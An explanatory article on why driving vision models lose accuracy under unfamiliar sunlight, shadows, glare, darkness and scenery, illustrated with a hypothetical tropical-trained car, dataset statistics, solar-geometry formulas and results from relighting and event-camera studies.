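# How sunlight, backgrounds, cameras and weather in training data cause errors in vision models

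## How a vision model comes to depend on its training conditions

A computer vision model is a program that takes an image and describes what it shows, for example by listing the objects with a box around each, or by labelling every pixel. Almost all current models are neural networks, which learn to recognise things such as pedestrians from images that people have labelled, rather than from rules that someone has written. Those images were taken on particular streets, at particular hours and with particular cameras, and accuracy often falls on images taken under other conditions. Differences in sunlight, background, camera and weather cause much of this drop.

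A hypothetical driverless car steers by cameras alone, without radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Its makers trained its model only on sunny daytime scenes from near the equator, then sent the car to work elsewhere. The training images show plenty of traffic, pedestrians and junctions, with short, hard shadows at midday and green roadside plants all year. They don't include dark roads, snow, fog, leafless winter trees, or a noon sun just above the rooftops. All the images also came from whatever cameras the makers happened to mount.

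### Fitting a network to labelled images

A network is a long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Pixel values go in and a prediction comes out. To train it, a program feeds in a small batch of labelled images and compares each prediction with its label. A loss function turns the mismatch into a number, low for a good prediction and high for a bad one. Calculus then shows, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and the program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. Then comes the next batch. Over very many steps this drives down the average loss:

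average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training images, y₁ to yₙ their labels, f is the network and ℓ the loss. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this average the empirical risk. The model's makers use it to estimate the quantity they care about, which is the expected loss over the whole population of images from which the training set came. The estimate is sound as long as that population stays the same. Under the "no shift" condition in the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), where training and test data follow one distribution, the average converges on the expected loss as the sample grows.

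But the sum includes only training images, so for the example car, no term involves a street at night. Suppose two settings of the parameters give identical outputs on every sunny tropical image, but at night one detects the pedestrians and the other detects none. Both have the same average loss, so minimising the loss does not favour the setting that works at night. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) states formally that training minimises the risk in the training domain and does not optimise the network for the risk in the domain where it is used.

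Wheels, kerbs and the outline of a walking person look similar in many kinds of weather, so a network that has learnt to recognise them may do well in conditions it never trained on, although training doesn't guarantee that it will.

The term "training distribution" covers both the range of conditions in the training images and how often each one occurs, because both affect what a model learns. Foggy scenes make up 0.1% of BDD100K, a large American driving dataset, according to *DriveDiTFit* (Tu, Ji and colleagues, 2024). Getting every foggy image wrong would add at most 0.1 percentage points to a network's overall error rate, so those errors have very little influence on training that minimises average error.

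A training dataset can have gaps between the conditions it covers as well as beyond them. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* illustrates this by representing each training image as a point, with dry roads in one cluster and wet roads in another. A frozen road falls far outside both clusters, so the system has no basis for a response. A damp road after the rain has stopped falls between them, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

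### When the conditions change

The general name for a difference between the conditions in training and the conditions in use is distribution shift. In symbols:

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x)

where P_train(x) is the probability of meeting an image x in the training data and P_use(x) the probability of meeting it on the road. An image also has a right answer y, and the joint probability splits into two factors, P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x): how often the image occurs, and which answer goes with it. In covariate shift, as *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) sets it out, only the first factor changes. That describes much of what happens to the example car. A picture of a pedestrian on a snowy street shows a pedestrian whether or not anyone trained on snow. The right answer has stayed put and the picture is merely new.

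The second factor can change too, and *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) reserves the term concept shift for that case. It seldom happens to a whole street scene. It happens easily to a single cue within the scene. In Singapore, where traffic keeps left, a vehicle in the right-hand lane of a two-way street is normally coming towards the camera. In Boston it is normally driving the same way. The full image still settles the matter, since it shows the front or the back of the vehicle, but a network that has come to rely on lane position will get Boston wrong. (Cues that predict the right answer in the training images but not in general go by the name of shortcuts.)

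A bigger dataset may not help when the link between input and answer has changed. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* shows mathematically that if the link has changed enough, error can rise steadily as more of the old data is added, because the model learns the old link more firmly. This result holds for simplified models, so it shows what can happen but doesn't predict how networks trained on road images will behave. Still, a network trained on Singapore streets would learn little about Boston lanes from ten times as many Singapore streets.

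Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when the training inputs and the inputs in use do not overlap, as is normal for a car that goes from tropical sun to a northern winter. To tell whether the answer for a snowy night scene has changed since training, one needs to know what the answer was in training, and the training data contain no such scene. A standard remedy, giving extra weight to the training images that most resemble the conditions of use, fails for the same reason, because there are no snowy night images to weight. Chen and Xia's alternative definition does not require overlap. It uses optimal transport, which pairs up the points of two distributions so that the total distance between them is as small as possible.

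### Unfamiliarity and signal loss

Koopman's team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. The system had apparently not been trained in rain or construction zones, where people wear such clothing. A person in a yellow raincoat is, if anything, easier to see than one in grey. This is an error of unfamiliarity, which arises when an image contains the information a model needs but the model never learned from images like it.

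When a pedestrian stands in front of a low sun, glare can drive every pixel in that part of the image to its maximum value. The camera then records the same numbers whether or not the pedestrian is there, so no model, however well trained, can use the image to distinguish the two scenes. Error that arises because glare, fog, darkness or too few pixels removed the information is called signal loss.

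More varied training data can fix errors caused by unfamiliarity but not those caused by signal loss, though it may teach a model to lower its confidence when part of the image is blank. Signal loss has to be handled with a different sensor, a better exposure, or a view from another angle or moment, or by slowing the car or not driving it. Most bad conditions cause both problems. At night, a street looks different from anything in the example car's training set, and darkness also hides things.

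### What the public driving datasets contain

Real training data are lopsided too, though less extremely than the example car's. Ibanez-Guzman, Taourarti and colleagues, most of them at the carmaker Renault, note that driving datasets usually come from the northern hemisphere. The table shows five of the public datasets researchers use most. Except for Cityscapes, the percentages come from Tu and colleagues, who count weather and time of day separately and group clear and cloudy skies together.

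| Dataset | Where | Clear or cloudy | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany | 100% | 100% | none |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | no heavy rain or snow, by design | all | none |
| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 78.1% | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| Waymo Open | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View | 99.4% | 81.0% | 9.9% |
| BDD100K | United States, chiefly New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | 66.0% | 52.6% | 40.4% |

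KITTI has the narrowest range of recording conditions. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues recorded its raw data in and around one city, during the day, on five days in September and October 2011. *Vision meets Robotics*, their paper on the dataset, lists night, tunnels, fog and rain as conditions to add later.

*The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents images filmed through spring, summer and autumn. The researchers deliberately left out heavy rain and snow because they believed such weather needs its own datasets. Even in these fair-weather images, a network scored 3.8 percentage points better on those from the end of the year than on the test set as a whole. The researchers suspected that the softer light of cloudy autumn days was the cause, so they sorted the images by outside temperature. The score was 4.5 points higher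 on cold days and 0.9 points lower on warm ones. Training specifically for cold or warm days improved results on the matching test images but not on a balanced set.

About 45% of nuScenes comes from Singapore, just over one degree north of the equator, so that part is the closest real counterpart to the example car's training set. The match is loose because Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) chose the routes and scenes in *nuScenes* for variety, and rain appears in 19.4% of the annotated frames across its two cities.

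Waymo Open has a fair number of night and dawn scenes but almost no bad weather. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) lists 798 training scenes, of which 646 are in daytime, 79 at night and 73 at dawn. *SPG* (2021), a paper on laser-based detection in the rain, reports that 99.5% of the validation frames come from dry weather. Tu and colleagues' two percentages together imply that at least 80.4% of Waymo Open combines daylight with a clear or cloudy sky.

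BDD100K covers the widest range of light and weather of the five datasets. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, collected 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each from tens of thousands of ordinary drivers. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) provide a usable count of the dataset's clear daytime images in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, where they drew 12,424 of them for training, about 18% of the 70,000 images in the full training set.

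Newer datasets cover much more of the world. *CROWD* (Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy, 2026) contains 36,204 hours of ordinary dashcam driving from 238 countries and territories, and the paper also lists an NVIDIA dataset that covers 25 countries. CROWD's manual labels record day or night but not the weather, and its object boxes are unchecked output from an existing detector, so it is more useful for widening geographic coverage than for measuring how accurate a network is in those places.

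### Measuring the loss of accuracy

Mahin and colleagues trained five object detectors only on clear daytime images from the BDD100K dataset. This setup is close to the example car's vision system, except that the images were not from the tropics. They then tested the detectors, without any adjustment, on fog, rain, snow and night scenes from a separate dataset, ACDC.

Their main score is mAP50, or mean average precision at 50% overlap. A detector draws a box, names a class and assigns a confidence score. The box counts as correct if the class is right and the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more of the real objects but also lets in more false alarms. Average precision summarizes this trade-off across thresholds as a number from 0 to 1 for each class, and mAP50 is the mean over the classes.

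One of the detectors, YOLO11m, scored 0.6818 on clear daytime images and 0.3165 at night. The relative drop expresses the loss as a share of the starting score:

(0.6818 − 0.3165) / 0.6818 = 53.58%

The other four detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their score at night. The score gives equal weight to cars, buses, trucks and people, even though the night test set contains 2,000 cars but only 57 buses and 22 trucks. YOLO11m's relative drop was 22% for cars, 35% for people and 91% for trucks. Without buses and trucks, its overall drop is about 27%.

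Mahin and colleagues also go too far in attributing the losses solely to the change of environment. Their clear-weather baseline comes from BDD100K and their bad-weather images from ACDC, so streets and cameras changed along with the weather. In fog, YOLO11m scored 0.6878, slightly above its clear-weather result. Either fog of that density does little harm or the foggy ACDC scenes were easier to begin with, and the comparison doesn't show which.

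A relative drop also doesn't show how much of the loss comes from unfamiliarity. To measure that, researchers have to train on the difficult images as well and see how much accuracy returns. Yu and colleagues did this within BDD100K, using 30,000 training images each time. Their scores run from 0 to 100 and use a stricter average precision that also requires tighter boxes, so they are not comparable with mAP50.

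| Trained on | Tested on daytime | Tested on other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other hours | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mixture | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The detector trained on daytime images scored 7.0 points lower on images from other hours than on daytime images. Training on those other hours instead recovered 1.7 points, and training on a random mixture recovered 2.4, roughly a third of the gap. Even the detector trained without daytime images did slightly better on daytime images. Most of the gap in this experiment therefore seems to come from harder images rather than a lack of relevant training data. Some of the remainder will be due to signal loss, and some may be due to smaller or more distant objects. A larger training set or a detector newer than this 2018 one might recover more.

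The usual score for models that label every pixel is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, Cordts and colleagues divide the number of correctly labelled pixels by the total of correct pixels, false alarms and misses, then average over the classes. If a network labels 80 road pixels correctly, adds 10 that are not road and misses 10 that are, its score for road is 80/100, or 0.8. The score does not depend on which pixels are wrong. Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues, in *Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving*, give the example of a solid lane line. A prediction that is too thin but unbroken can score lower than one of the right width with gaps in it, even though the gaps make the line dashed, which has a different meaning in traffic.

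All of these scores come from recorded images, where a mistake has no effect on the next image. In a closed-loop test, the model's steering determines what its cameras record next. A small steering error can take the car towards the kerb, where careful human drivers rarely filmed, and the next error may be larger. The car may instead correct itself, and the model may detect an object it missed in the previous frame before any harm is done. A 54% drop in mAP50 therefore does not correspond to any particular number of crashes.

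## Sun path, shadows, glare and darkness

If the example car moves from Singapore to Oslo, the light changes even when the sky is equally clear. The sun is lower, so shadows are longer, colours shift and the sun is more often in front of the camera. In winter, the sun sets before the working day ends. These changes depend on latitude, date and time of day, so before shipping the car, its makers could calculate much of what their training images lack.

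### The height of the sun

Solar elevation, the angle of the sun above the horizon, follows from this formula:

sin(elevation) = sin(lat) · sin(decl) + cos(lat) · cos(decl) · cos(hour angle)

Here lat is the latitude, positive in the north and negative in the south. The declination, decl, is the latitude where the sun passes directly overhead that day. It swings from 23.4° north in late June to 23.4° south in late December. The hour angle is 0° at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15° per hour. At noon its cosine is 1, and the formula shrinks to:

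noon elevation = 90° − |lat − decl|

On level ground, an upright object of height h casts a shadow of length h / tan(elevation). For a pedestrian 1.7 m tall, the noon shadows are:

| City | Latitude | Time of year | Noon elevation | Shadow | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1.4° N | late June | 68° | 0.7 m | south |
| Singapore | 1.4° N | late December | 65° | 0.8 m | north |
| Oslo | 59.9° N | late June | 54° | 1.3 m | north |
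| Oslo | 59.9° N | late December | 6.7° | 14.5 m | north |
| Sydney | 33.9° S | late December | 80° | 0.3 m | south |
| Sydney | 33.9° S | late June | 33° | 2.6 m | south |

Oslo's midday light in June is much like mid-morning in Singapore, so the mismatch is mostly a winter problem.

Singapore's noon sun never drops below about 65°, and its long morning and evening shadows pass quickly. Near the equator the sun climbs almost straight up, at about 15° an hour, so it spends only around 40 minutes below 10° after sunrise and another 40 before sunset, or a ninth of the daylight hours. In Oslo the same climb takes about 80 minutes at the equinoxes, and in late December the sun never reaches 10° at all. If the makers of the example car filmed only between nine and five, they have no images with a low sun. Filming soon after dawn would have given them some, but far fewer than an Oslo winter requires.

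### Does the hemisphere matter?

In northern mid-latitudes, the sun is in the south at midday and, to someone facing it, moves from left to right over the day. In southern mid-latitudes, it is in the north at midday and moves from right to left. One might therefore expect a model trained in Germany to struggle in Australia.

For a car that drives in all directions this should make very little difference. A camera on the car records the sun's direction relative to the way the car is pointing:

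relative azimuth = solar azimuth − heading

Solar azimuth is the compass direction of the sun, and relative azimuth is that direction measured from the car's heading. If the car is equally likely to be heading in any direction at any given hour, then every relative azimuth is equally likely, wherever the sun is. The sun is then ahead, behind, to the left and to the right equally often in both Hamburg and Melbourne, whether it is high or low.

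The sun's elevation does not cancel in this way, because turning the car doesn't raise or lower the sun. But places equally far north and south of the equator get similar elevations over the year. Los Angeles and Sydney both lie about 34° from the equator, and the noon sun in Sydney in June is as high as in Los Angeles in December. The example car's distance from the equator therefore matters much more than whether it goes north or south. Its training images also include noon sun from both directions, since Singapore's noon sun is in the north from late March to mid-September and in the south for the rest of the year.

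This cancelling fails when headings are not evenly spread. A shuttle that drives east along the same road every noon has the sun on its right in Hamburg and on its left in Melbourne. A traffic camera that faces south has the midday sun in front of it in Germany and behind it in Australia. Aerial images are the clearest case because they usually have north at the top, so midday shadows point up the picture in Europe and down it in southern Australia. A model that finds buildings by the dark strip along their upper edge has learnt a shortcut that fails south of the tropics.

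No study seems to have isolated the effect of hemisphere. A simulator could do so by keeping the streets fixed and moving only the sun. Comparing European with Australian photographs would not work, because Australian traffic keeps left and the plants and buildings differ too. Carlson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2019) came close to having the necessary images in *Shadow Transfer*. They rendered the same 100 drives under nine sun positions, eight of which form mirrored pairs. However, they used the images to judge a relighting method and did not compare a detector's accuracy within the pairs. Without such a comparison, the case against a large hemisphere effect on cars with varied routes rests only on geometry.

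### Mirroring the training images

Training programs commonly flip a random half of their images left to right, an easy way to add variety. This fixes the eastbound shuttle's problem. The flip moves the sun from the right of the car to the left and reverses the shadows, so noon light in Hamburg looks like noon light in Melbourne.

A left-to-right flip does not help on a road that runs north and south, because a change of hemisphere there moves the midday sun from ahead of the car to behind it. An aerial image with north at the top needs a top-to-bottom flip. Flipping does little for the example car in Oslo, because no flip changes the sun's elevation or the colour of its light, or turns day into night.

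Flipping also damages some images by reversing their lettering. It turns a "no left turn" sign into a "no right turn" sign, so the label is wrong unless the program swaps it. If the model outputs a steering angle, the program has to reverse that too.

A flipped image of a Singapore street shows traffic keeping right, as in Boston. This is useful for training a detector, because it can no longer use lane position as a shortcut, but it means that half of the images show the wrong side of the road for the part of the system that decides where to drive. A sensible compromise is to flip images when training a model to detect vehicles and people, and to leave them unflipped when training it to read signs or choose a lane.

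### Shadows, shading and colour

A low sun also changes which surfaces are bright. The direct sunlight falling on each square metre is proportional to sin(elevation) on a level road and to cos(elevation) on an upright surface facing the sun. The ratio of upright to level is therefore 1/tan(elevation), which is also the ratio of a shadow's length to the object's height.

At Singapore's lowest noon sun, the sunny side of a pedestrian receives a little under half as much direct light as the road. At noon in Oslo in late December, it receives 8.5 times as much. Light from the rest of the sky softens both contrasts, but a pedestrian who usually appears darker than the road in the training images may still appear far brighter than the road in an Oslo winter, or almost black if the sun is behind them.

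Sunlight changes colour when the sun is low because it crosses more air, about eight times as much at 6.7° above the horizon as from directly overhead. Air scatters blue light more strongly than red, so the direct beam turns yellow or orange. Shadows, which receive light only from the sky, look bluer by comparison.

Cast shadows add edges to the road where there is no object. A shadow 14.5 m long can cross four lanes, and a network may mistake its outline for a kerb or a person. A building's shadow can also hide a pedestrian in dark clothes. Carlson and colleagues ran a network trained on the Cityscapes dataset on images of one scene in Oxford, taken within hours of each other. The network's labels changed drastically between images, especially where the shadows and brightness had changed. The researchers show a few pictures and report no score, so the example doesn't show how common such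 errors are.

Cloud removes most cast shadows, but that doesn't necessarily help a network trained on sunny images, which may have come to rely on, for instance, the dark patch beneath a parked car. In *SHIFT*, Sun, Segu and colleagues tested several kinds of network they had trained only on clear daytime scenes. The SHIFT dataset has 2.5 million frames from the driving simulator CARLA. It sorts scenes into day, dawn or dusk, and night by the height of the sun, so its results come closest to showing how accuracy varies with solar elevation.

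| Task | Clear day | Overcast day | Dawn or dusk | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling every pixel (mIoU, %) | 83.6 | 79.4 | 60.8 | 42.8 |
| Detecting objects (mean average precision, %) | 46.9 | 41.1 | 37.3 | 15.4 |
| Tracking objects between frames (%) | 56.2 | 46.2 | 44.7 | 16.5 |
| Estimating distance (error, lower is better) | 9.6 | 8.9 | 19.7 | 27.9 |

The detector lost 12% of its score under an overcast sky, while distance estimates improved slightly. By contrast, the Cityscapes network that did better on cold days was trained on images from three seasons, so its training data already included soft light.

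The fall at dawn and dusk is more striking because these scenes still have some daylight and their skies are clear. Accuracy drops by 27% for pixel labelling and 20% for detection, and the error in distance doubles. Sun, Segu and colleagues report only one figure per task for the whole class, so we can't tell whether accuracy falls steadily as the sun sinks or drops suddenly near the horizon. The difference matters in Oslo in December, when the sun stays low all day. The simulated low sun only approximates a real one, although the researchers found similar trends when they repeated the pixel-labelling and detection tests on real BDD100K images.

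### Driving into a low sun

The sun causes glare when it is low, roughly in line with the road, and nothing blocks it. The sun's position is easy to calculate and maps give the direction of every road, so glare is one of the more predictable hazards. *A novel method for predicting and mapping the presence of sun glare* (2018) presents a way to forecast glare from Google Street View images, wherever those images exist.

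Which roads are at risk depends on latitude. Near the equator, a sun below 10° is always within about 24° of due east or due west, so it mostly affects roads that run that way. In Oslo in late December, the sun stays between the south-east and the south-west all day, so a car driving south can have the sun ahead for hours.

Around the image of the sun, the sensor saturates and loses all detail. Strong light can also affect other parts of the image through lens flare. *A Reference-Free Lens-Flare-Aware Detector for Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Willems and colleagues, 2026) explains that dust and scratches on a lens scatter the light and the glass surfaces inside reflect it, so some of it lands on the wrong parts of the sensor. Flare can hide an object or look like one. At night, a detector may mistake it for a vehicle because headlights also appear as pairs of bright spots. Flare is worse in older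 cars because their lenses have collected scratches over the years.

Some glare errors occur because models have seen too little glare, and training on glare images reduces them. *GLARE* (2022) is a dataset of 2,157 images of American traffic signs in strong sun glare, taken from 33 dashcam videos. Standard detectors averaged 19.4 out of 100 on it, while detectors trained on glare images averaged 42.3. The images evidently contained enough information to find many of the signs despite the glare.

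That gain probably overstates how much training can reduce errors from glare in general. The dataset has only 33 videos, so the detectors may also have learnt the look of particular dashcams and roads. Annotators can also label only the signs they can make out, so the dataset probably leaves out signs that glare hid completely, which no training could teach a detector to find.

Ma and colleagues tried correcting a detector's confidence instead. A small network estimates how badly flare affects the image inside each box the detector proposes, and raises or lowers the box's confidence accordingly. On BDD100K images with artificial flare, average precision rose from 0.643 to 0.653 for cars and from 0.519 to 0.540 for traffic lights. A version that was also given the same image without flare, which no real car could have, reached only 0.659 for cars. This method can't gain much more because it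 only re-scores boxes and can't add one where the detector proposed nothing. Removing the flare from the image first has a worse flaw, because Ma and colleagues found that removal programs sometimes erase traffic lights, which are also bright spots.

### Darkness

At night, headlamps, street lamps and windows light a street, so the light comes from many directions and fades within metres. There is also far less light than by day, which limits what any camera can record.

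A pixel in effect counts photons, and a count that averages N varies randomly by about √N. Suppose a dark coat reflects 5% less light than the wall behind it. If a pixel receives 10,000 photons from the wall, it receives 500 fewer from the coat, a difference that is easy to detect because the random variation is only about 100. In dimmer light, if the wall provides 100 photons, the coat provides 5 fewer, which is too small a difference to distinguish from a random variation of about 10. Averaging over neighbouring pixels recovers some of the difference but blurs fine detail, so distant pedestrians disappear first.

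Unfamiliarity with night scenes causes another part of the night-time errors. *DarkDriving* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of this. On a closed 69-acre test field in China, the researchers had an automated car follow the same paths by day and by night, and kept 9,538 pairs of images whose positions match to within a few centimetres. A detector trained on a broad collection of everyday photographs had an average precision of 0.316 for cars at 50% overlap on the night images. After further training on the daytime images from the field, its score at night fell to 0.166.

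Both versions processed the same night images, so signal loss cannot explain the difference. The extra training made the detector worse at night, even though the training images showed the same roads and parked cars. The example car's makers could cause the same problem by refining a good general-purpose detector on their sunny footage, and they might not notice because all their own tests would be sunny too.

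In SHIFT, the detector's score fell by 67% from clear day to night, similar to the 50% to 63% that Mahin and colleagues' detectors lost on real images. Sun, Segu and colleagues also tried to adapt a pixel-labelling network to night using unlabelled images. Adapting it in one step raised its mIoU from 42.8 to 45.3, and adapting it gradually, through dusk, raised it to 47.3. The gradual method recovered about a ninth of the 40.8-point gap.

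They also let the network adjust itself frame by frame while the simulated sun went down. Its accuracy improved at night but fell by day, and its daytime accuracy did not recover when the sun rose again, so a car that adapted this way through an evening would drive worse the next morning.

#### Event cameras

Event cameras might avoid part of the problem. An ordinary camera records how bright each point is, while each pixel in an event camera signals only when its brightness changes by a certain proportion. An edge between a light and a dark surface can produce the same proportional change at noon and under a street lamp, so an event camera's output should depend less on the time of day.

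Sevinc, Wu and Cruz (2025), in *Towards Closing the Domain Gap with Event Cameras*, tested this with recordings from a sensor that captures ordinary and event images at once. From day to night, the average pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, fell from 160 to 14 in the ordinary greyscale images but only from 112 to 104 in the event images, which were gathered into frames of 50 milliseconds. The researchers then trained networks to predict the steering wheel's angle from a single frame. The table gives the typical error in degrees, measured as the root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

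| Training images | Ordinary camera, day | Ordinary camera, night | Event camera, day | Event camera, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 16.31 | 21.36 | 11.75 | 20.78 |
| About 80% day, 20% night | 16.49 | 18.07 | 11.60 | 11.81 |

When a fifth of the training images were taken at night, the event camera did about as well at night as by day, and much better than the ordinary camera. When all the training images were taken by day, both cameras failed at night, with predictions about as good as always guessing the same angle. Sevinc and colleagues suspect that the networks had overfitted to details of the daytime recordings.

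With event cameras, the example car would therefore still depend on its training data, but it could learn much more from a modest amount of night footage. The results slightly overstate how well both cameras perform, because the test images come from the ends of the same recordings as the training images, and the researchers kept the version of each network that scored best on the test. The results also come from recorded footage, not a closed-loop test.

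### Relighting

Filming in every kind of light is slow and expensive, so developers can instead change the light in images digitally. They can relight the training images, so that the model learns from conditions that nobody filmed. Or the car can relight its camera images on the road, so that they resemble the images the model was trained on.

#### Relighting the training images

Shadow Transfer was an early attempt to relight driving scenes for a chosen sun position. One network predicts the brightness of every pixel and a second predicts its colour, using the distance and type of each surface and the position of the sun. Carlson and colleagues compared the results with simulated images of the same scene under the intended sun. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the method averaged between 0.70 and 0.82, depending on the sun's position, and beat the better of two rival methods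 in eight of nine positions. The images were somewhat blurred, and the researchers did not test whether training on them improved detection.

Pun, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran that test in *Neural Lighting Simulation for Urban Scenes*. Their system, LightSim, reconstructs a street in three dimensions from camera and lidar recordings. It estimates how bright the sky is in each direction and calculates the sun's direction from GPS and the time of day. It can then render the street under a different sky, with new shadows in the right places, and a neural network refines the rendered image.

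The researchers trained a detector on 68 short recordings of city streets and tested it on 35 from a suburb, where the light was different. Adding copies of the training scenes under three other skies raised mean average precision from 32.1 to 36.6. Other ways of varying the images changed the score by −1.8 to +3.0 points. One of the three skies came from a recording on El Camino Real, a long suburban road in California. That sky may have matched the test conditions more closely than developers could expect when they don't know where a car will go.

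Pun and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in LightSim that would hurt the example car in particular. The system has trouble removing strong shadows from images taken in bright sun, and every image in the car's training set was taken in bright sun. LightSim is best at turning one kind of daylight into another. It cannot simulate street lamps, traffic lights or headlights, so it would help less with night scenes, the largest gap in the car's training set.

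Newer image generators can turn daytime images into night scenes, but the labels copied from the daytime images have to stay correct. If the generator moves a pedestrian or makes one disappear into the dark, the copied box no longer surrounds anyone, and the detector learns from a false example. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, trained their generator with a penalty for this. A separate detector examines each generated image, and the penalty grows if that detector no longer finds the pedestrians where the daytime labels put them.

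They measured the share of pedestrians missed on real night images from European cities, averaged over a range of permitted false alarms:

| Training after the daytime images | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% |
| Generated night images | 16% | 18% |
| Generated images and some real night images | 14% | 17% |
| Full set of 4,000 real night images | 14% | 16% |

Pedestron, a pedestrian detector, did as well when trained on about 850 real night images and 4,266 generated ones as when trained on 4,000 real ones. The general-purpose detector YOLO gained much less from the generated images. George and colleagues did not train a detector on the 850 real images alone, so it is unclear how much the generated images contributed to the improvement in the third row. The generator also has to learn from real night photographs, so someone still has to film at night, although most of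 the footage will not need labels.

#### Relighting on the road

Relighting live images requires no change to the detector, but the results are inconsistent. Wang and colleagues used six programs to brighten night images before passing them to their general-purpose detector. Five of the programs lowered its score, and the sixth raised it from 0.316 to 0.363. For the detector refined on daytime images, that sixth program raised the score from 0.166 to 0.550, which looks like a large recovery.

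However, the program may partly have been reproducing cars memorised during training. The researchers trained it on day and night pairs from the same test field and split each sequence at random between training and test sets, so most test images probably have close neighbours in the training set, with the same cars parked in the same places. When Wang and colleagues applied the program to front-camera images of night scenes from nuScenes, the score of a camera-only 3D object detector rose from 0.134 to 0.148.

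Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Diffusion Relighting as a Neural Sensor*, tested live relighting in a closed loop. In the CARLA simulator, a car drove around a racetrack with about 90 traffic cones per lap, using a detector refined only on clear daylight images. A large image generator redrew each frame in neutral, even light in 62 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 m. The figures are the percentage of cones that the car hit, averaged over five laps.

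| Light | No relighting | Relighting |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 22.5% | – |
| Sunset | 32.8% | 21.4% |
| Night | 32.6% | 24.6% |

By this measure, relighting removed nearly all of the harm from poor light. But the paper's tables are inconsistent on the sunset result. With relighting always on, one table gives 19.4 collisions per lap and another gives 30.4, which is no better than the 29.8 without relighting. The night result also varied widely from lap to lap. Finding only cones is also an easy test compared with detecting people and vehicles on a crowded street.

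Relighting can reduce accuracy when the detector already works well on the original images. On simulated sunset images from the Virtual KITTI dataset, a detector trained on clear daylight images scored 0.905 on the originals and 0.810 on the relit versions. The generator fills in plausible details, and some of them, such as altered lettering, are wrong. If a pedestrian is completely lost in the darkness, the image contains no information for restoring them, and the generator will most likely produce a well-lit, empty road.

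Xu and colleagues therefore propose relighting a frame only when the detector's most confident detection in it falls below 0.3. So far they have tested this rule only by replaying recorded confidence scores, without letting it affect the driving. Relighting would stay off if the detector missed a pedestrian but detected a well-lit car nearby with confidence above 0.3.

Confidence scores are also least reliable at night. Sun, Segu and colleagues measured the calibration of networks that label every pixel, meaning how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. With the simplest measure of confidence, the average mismatch rose from 3.3% on clear days to 64.7% at night in simulation, and from 9.6% to 48.6% on real images from BDD100K.

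## Background scenery

If the example car reached Oslo on a day when the light matched Singapore's, the scenery would still be new, with bare birches and snowbanks instead of palms and clipped hedges. Scenery seldom hides objects. A pedestrian in front of a snowbank fills as many pixels as one in front of a hedge, so an error caused by a change of background alone usually comes from unfamiliarity rather than signal loss.

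### How a background outvotes an object

Training does not distinguish shortcuts, such as lane position in Singapore, from cues that hold everywhere, because the loss depends only on whether predictions match labels. Many shortcuts come from backgrounds, which often fill most of the picture. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) points out that background features also tend to be simple. For example, a large patch of green is easier to learn than the shape of a cow's head.

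Suppose a network has to decide whether a vehicle is a bus or a lorry. In the training city, buses mostly run along shopping streets and lorries mostly pass warehouses. The vehicle's shape gives the right answer 90% of the time and the street gives it 95% of the time. If buses and lorries are equally common and the two cues err independently, the best weight for each cue is its log-odds, the logarithm of how often it is right divided by how often it is wrong:

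shape: ln(0.90 / 0.10) = ln 9 = 2.20

street: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 = 2.94

Weights add when the cues agree and subtract when they disagree. A bus on a shopping street scores 2.20 + 2.94 = 5.14, which corresponds to a 99.4% probability of "bus". In a new city, a bus driving past a warehouse scores 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74. The network assigns "bus" a probability of only about 32% and classifies the vehicle as a lorry.

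The street has the larger weight, so the network's answer always follows the street. In the training city, this makes the network right 95% of the time, more often than if it used shape alone, so testing it on more images from that city would not reveal the problem. In a city where buses and lorries share every street, the network would be right half the time, although shape alone would still give the right answer 90% of the time.

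A second shape cue, equally reliable and independent of the first, would raise the probability of "bus" beside the warehouse from 32% to 81%. A clear view of an object usually provides several such cues, so scenery should matter most when the object is small, distant or half hidden.

### The tank story

The field's most famous example of a shortcut probably never happened. In the usual version of the story, the US Army trained a neural network on photographs of forest, half of which contained camouflaged tanks. The network classified every photograph held back for testing correctly, but did no better than chance on new ones from the Pentagon. The photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learnt to recognise the weather.

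Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the tank story going back to the early 1990s and found no original source for any of them. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the telltale cue was cloud, the angle of the shadows or a darker roll of film. In some, the tanks were photographed in sunshine.

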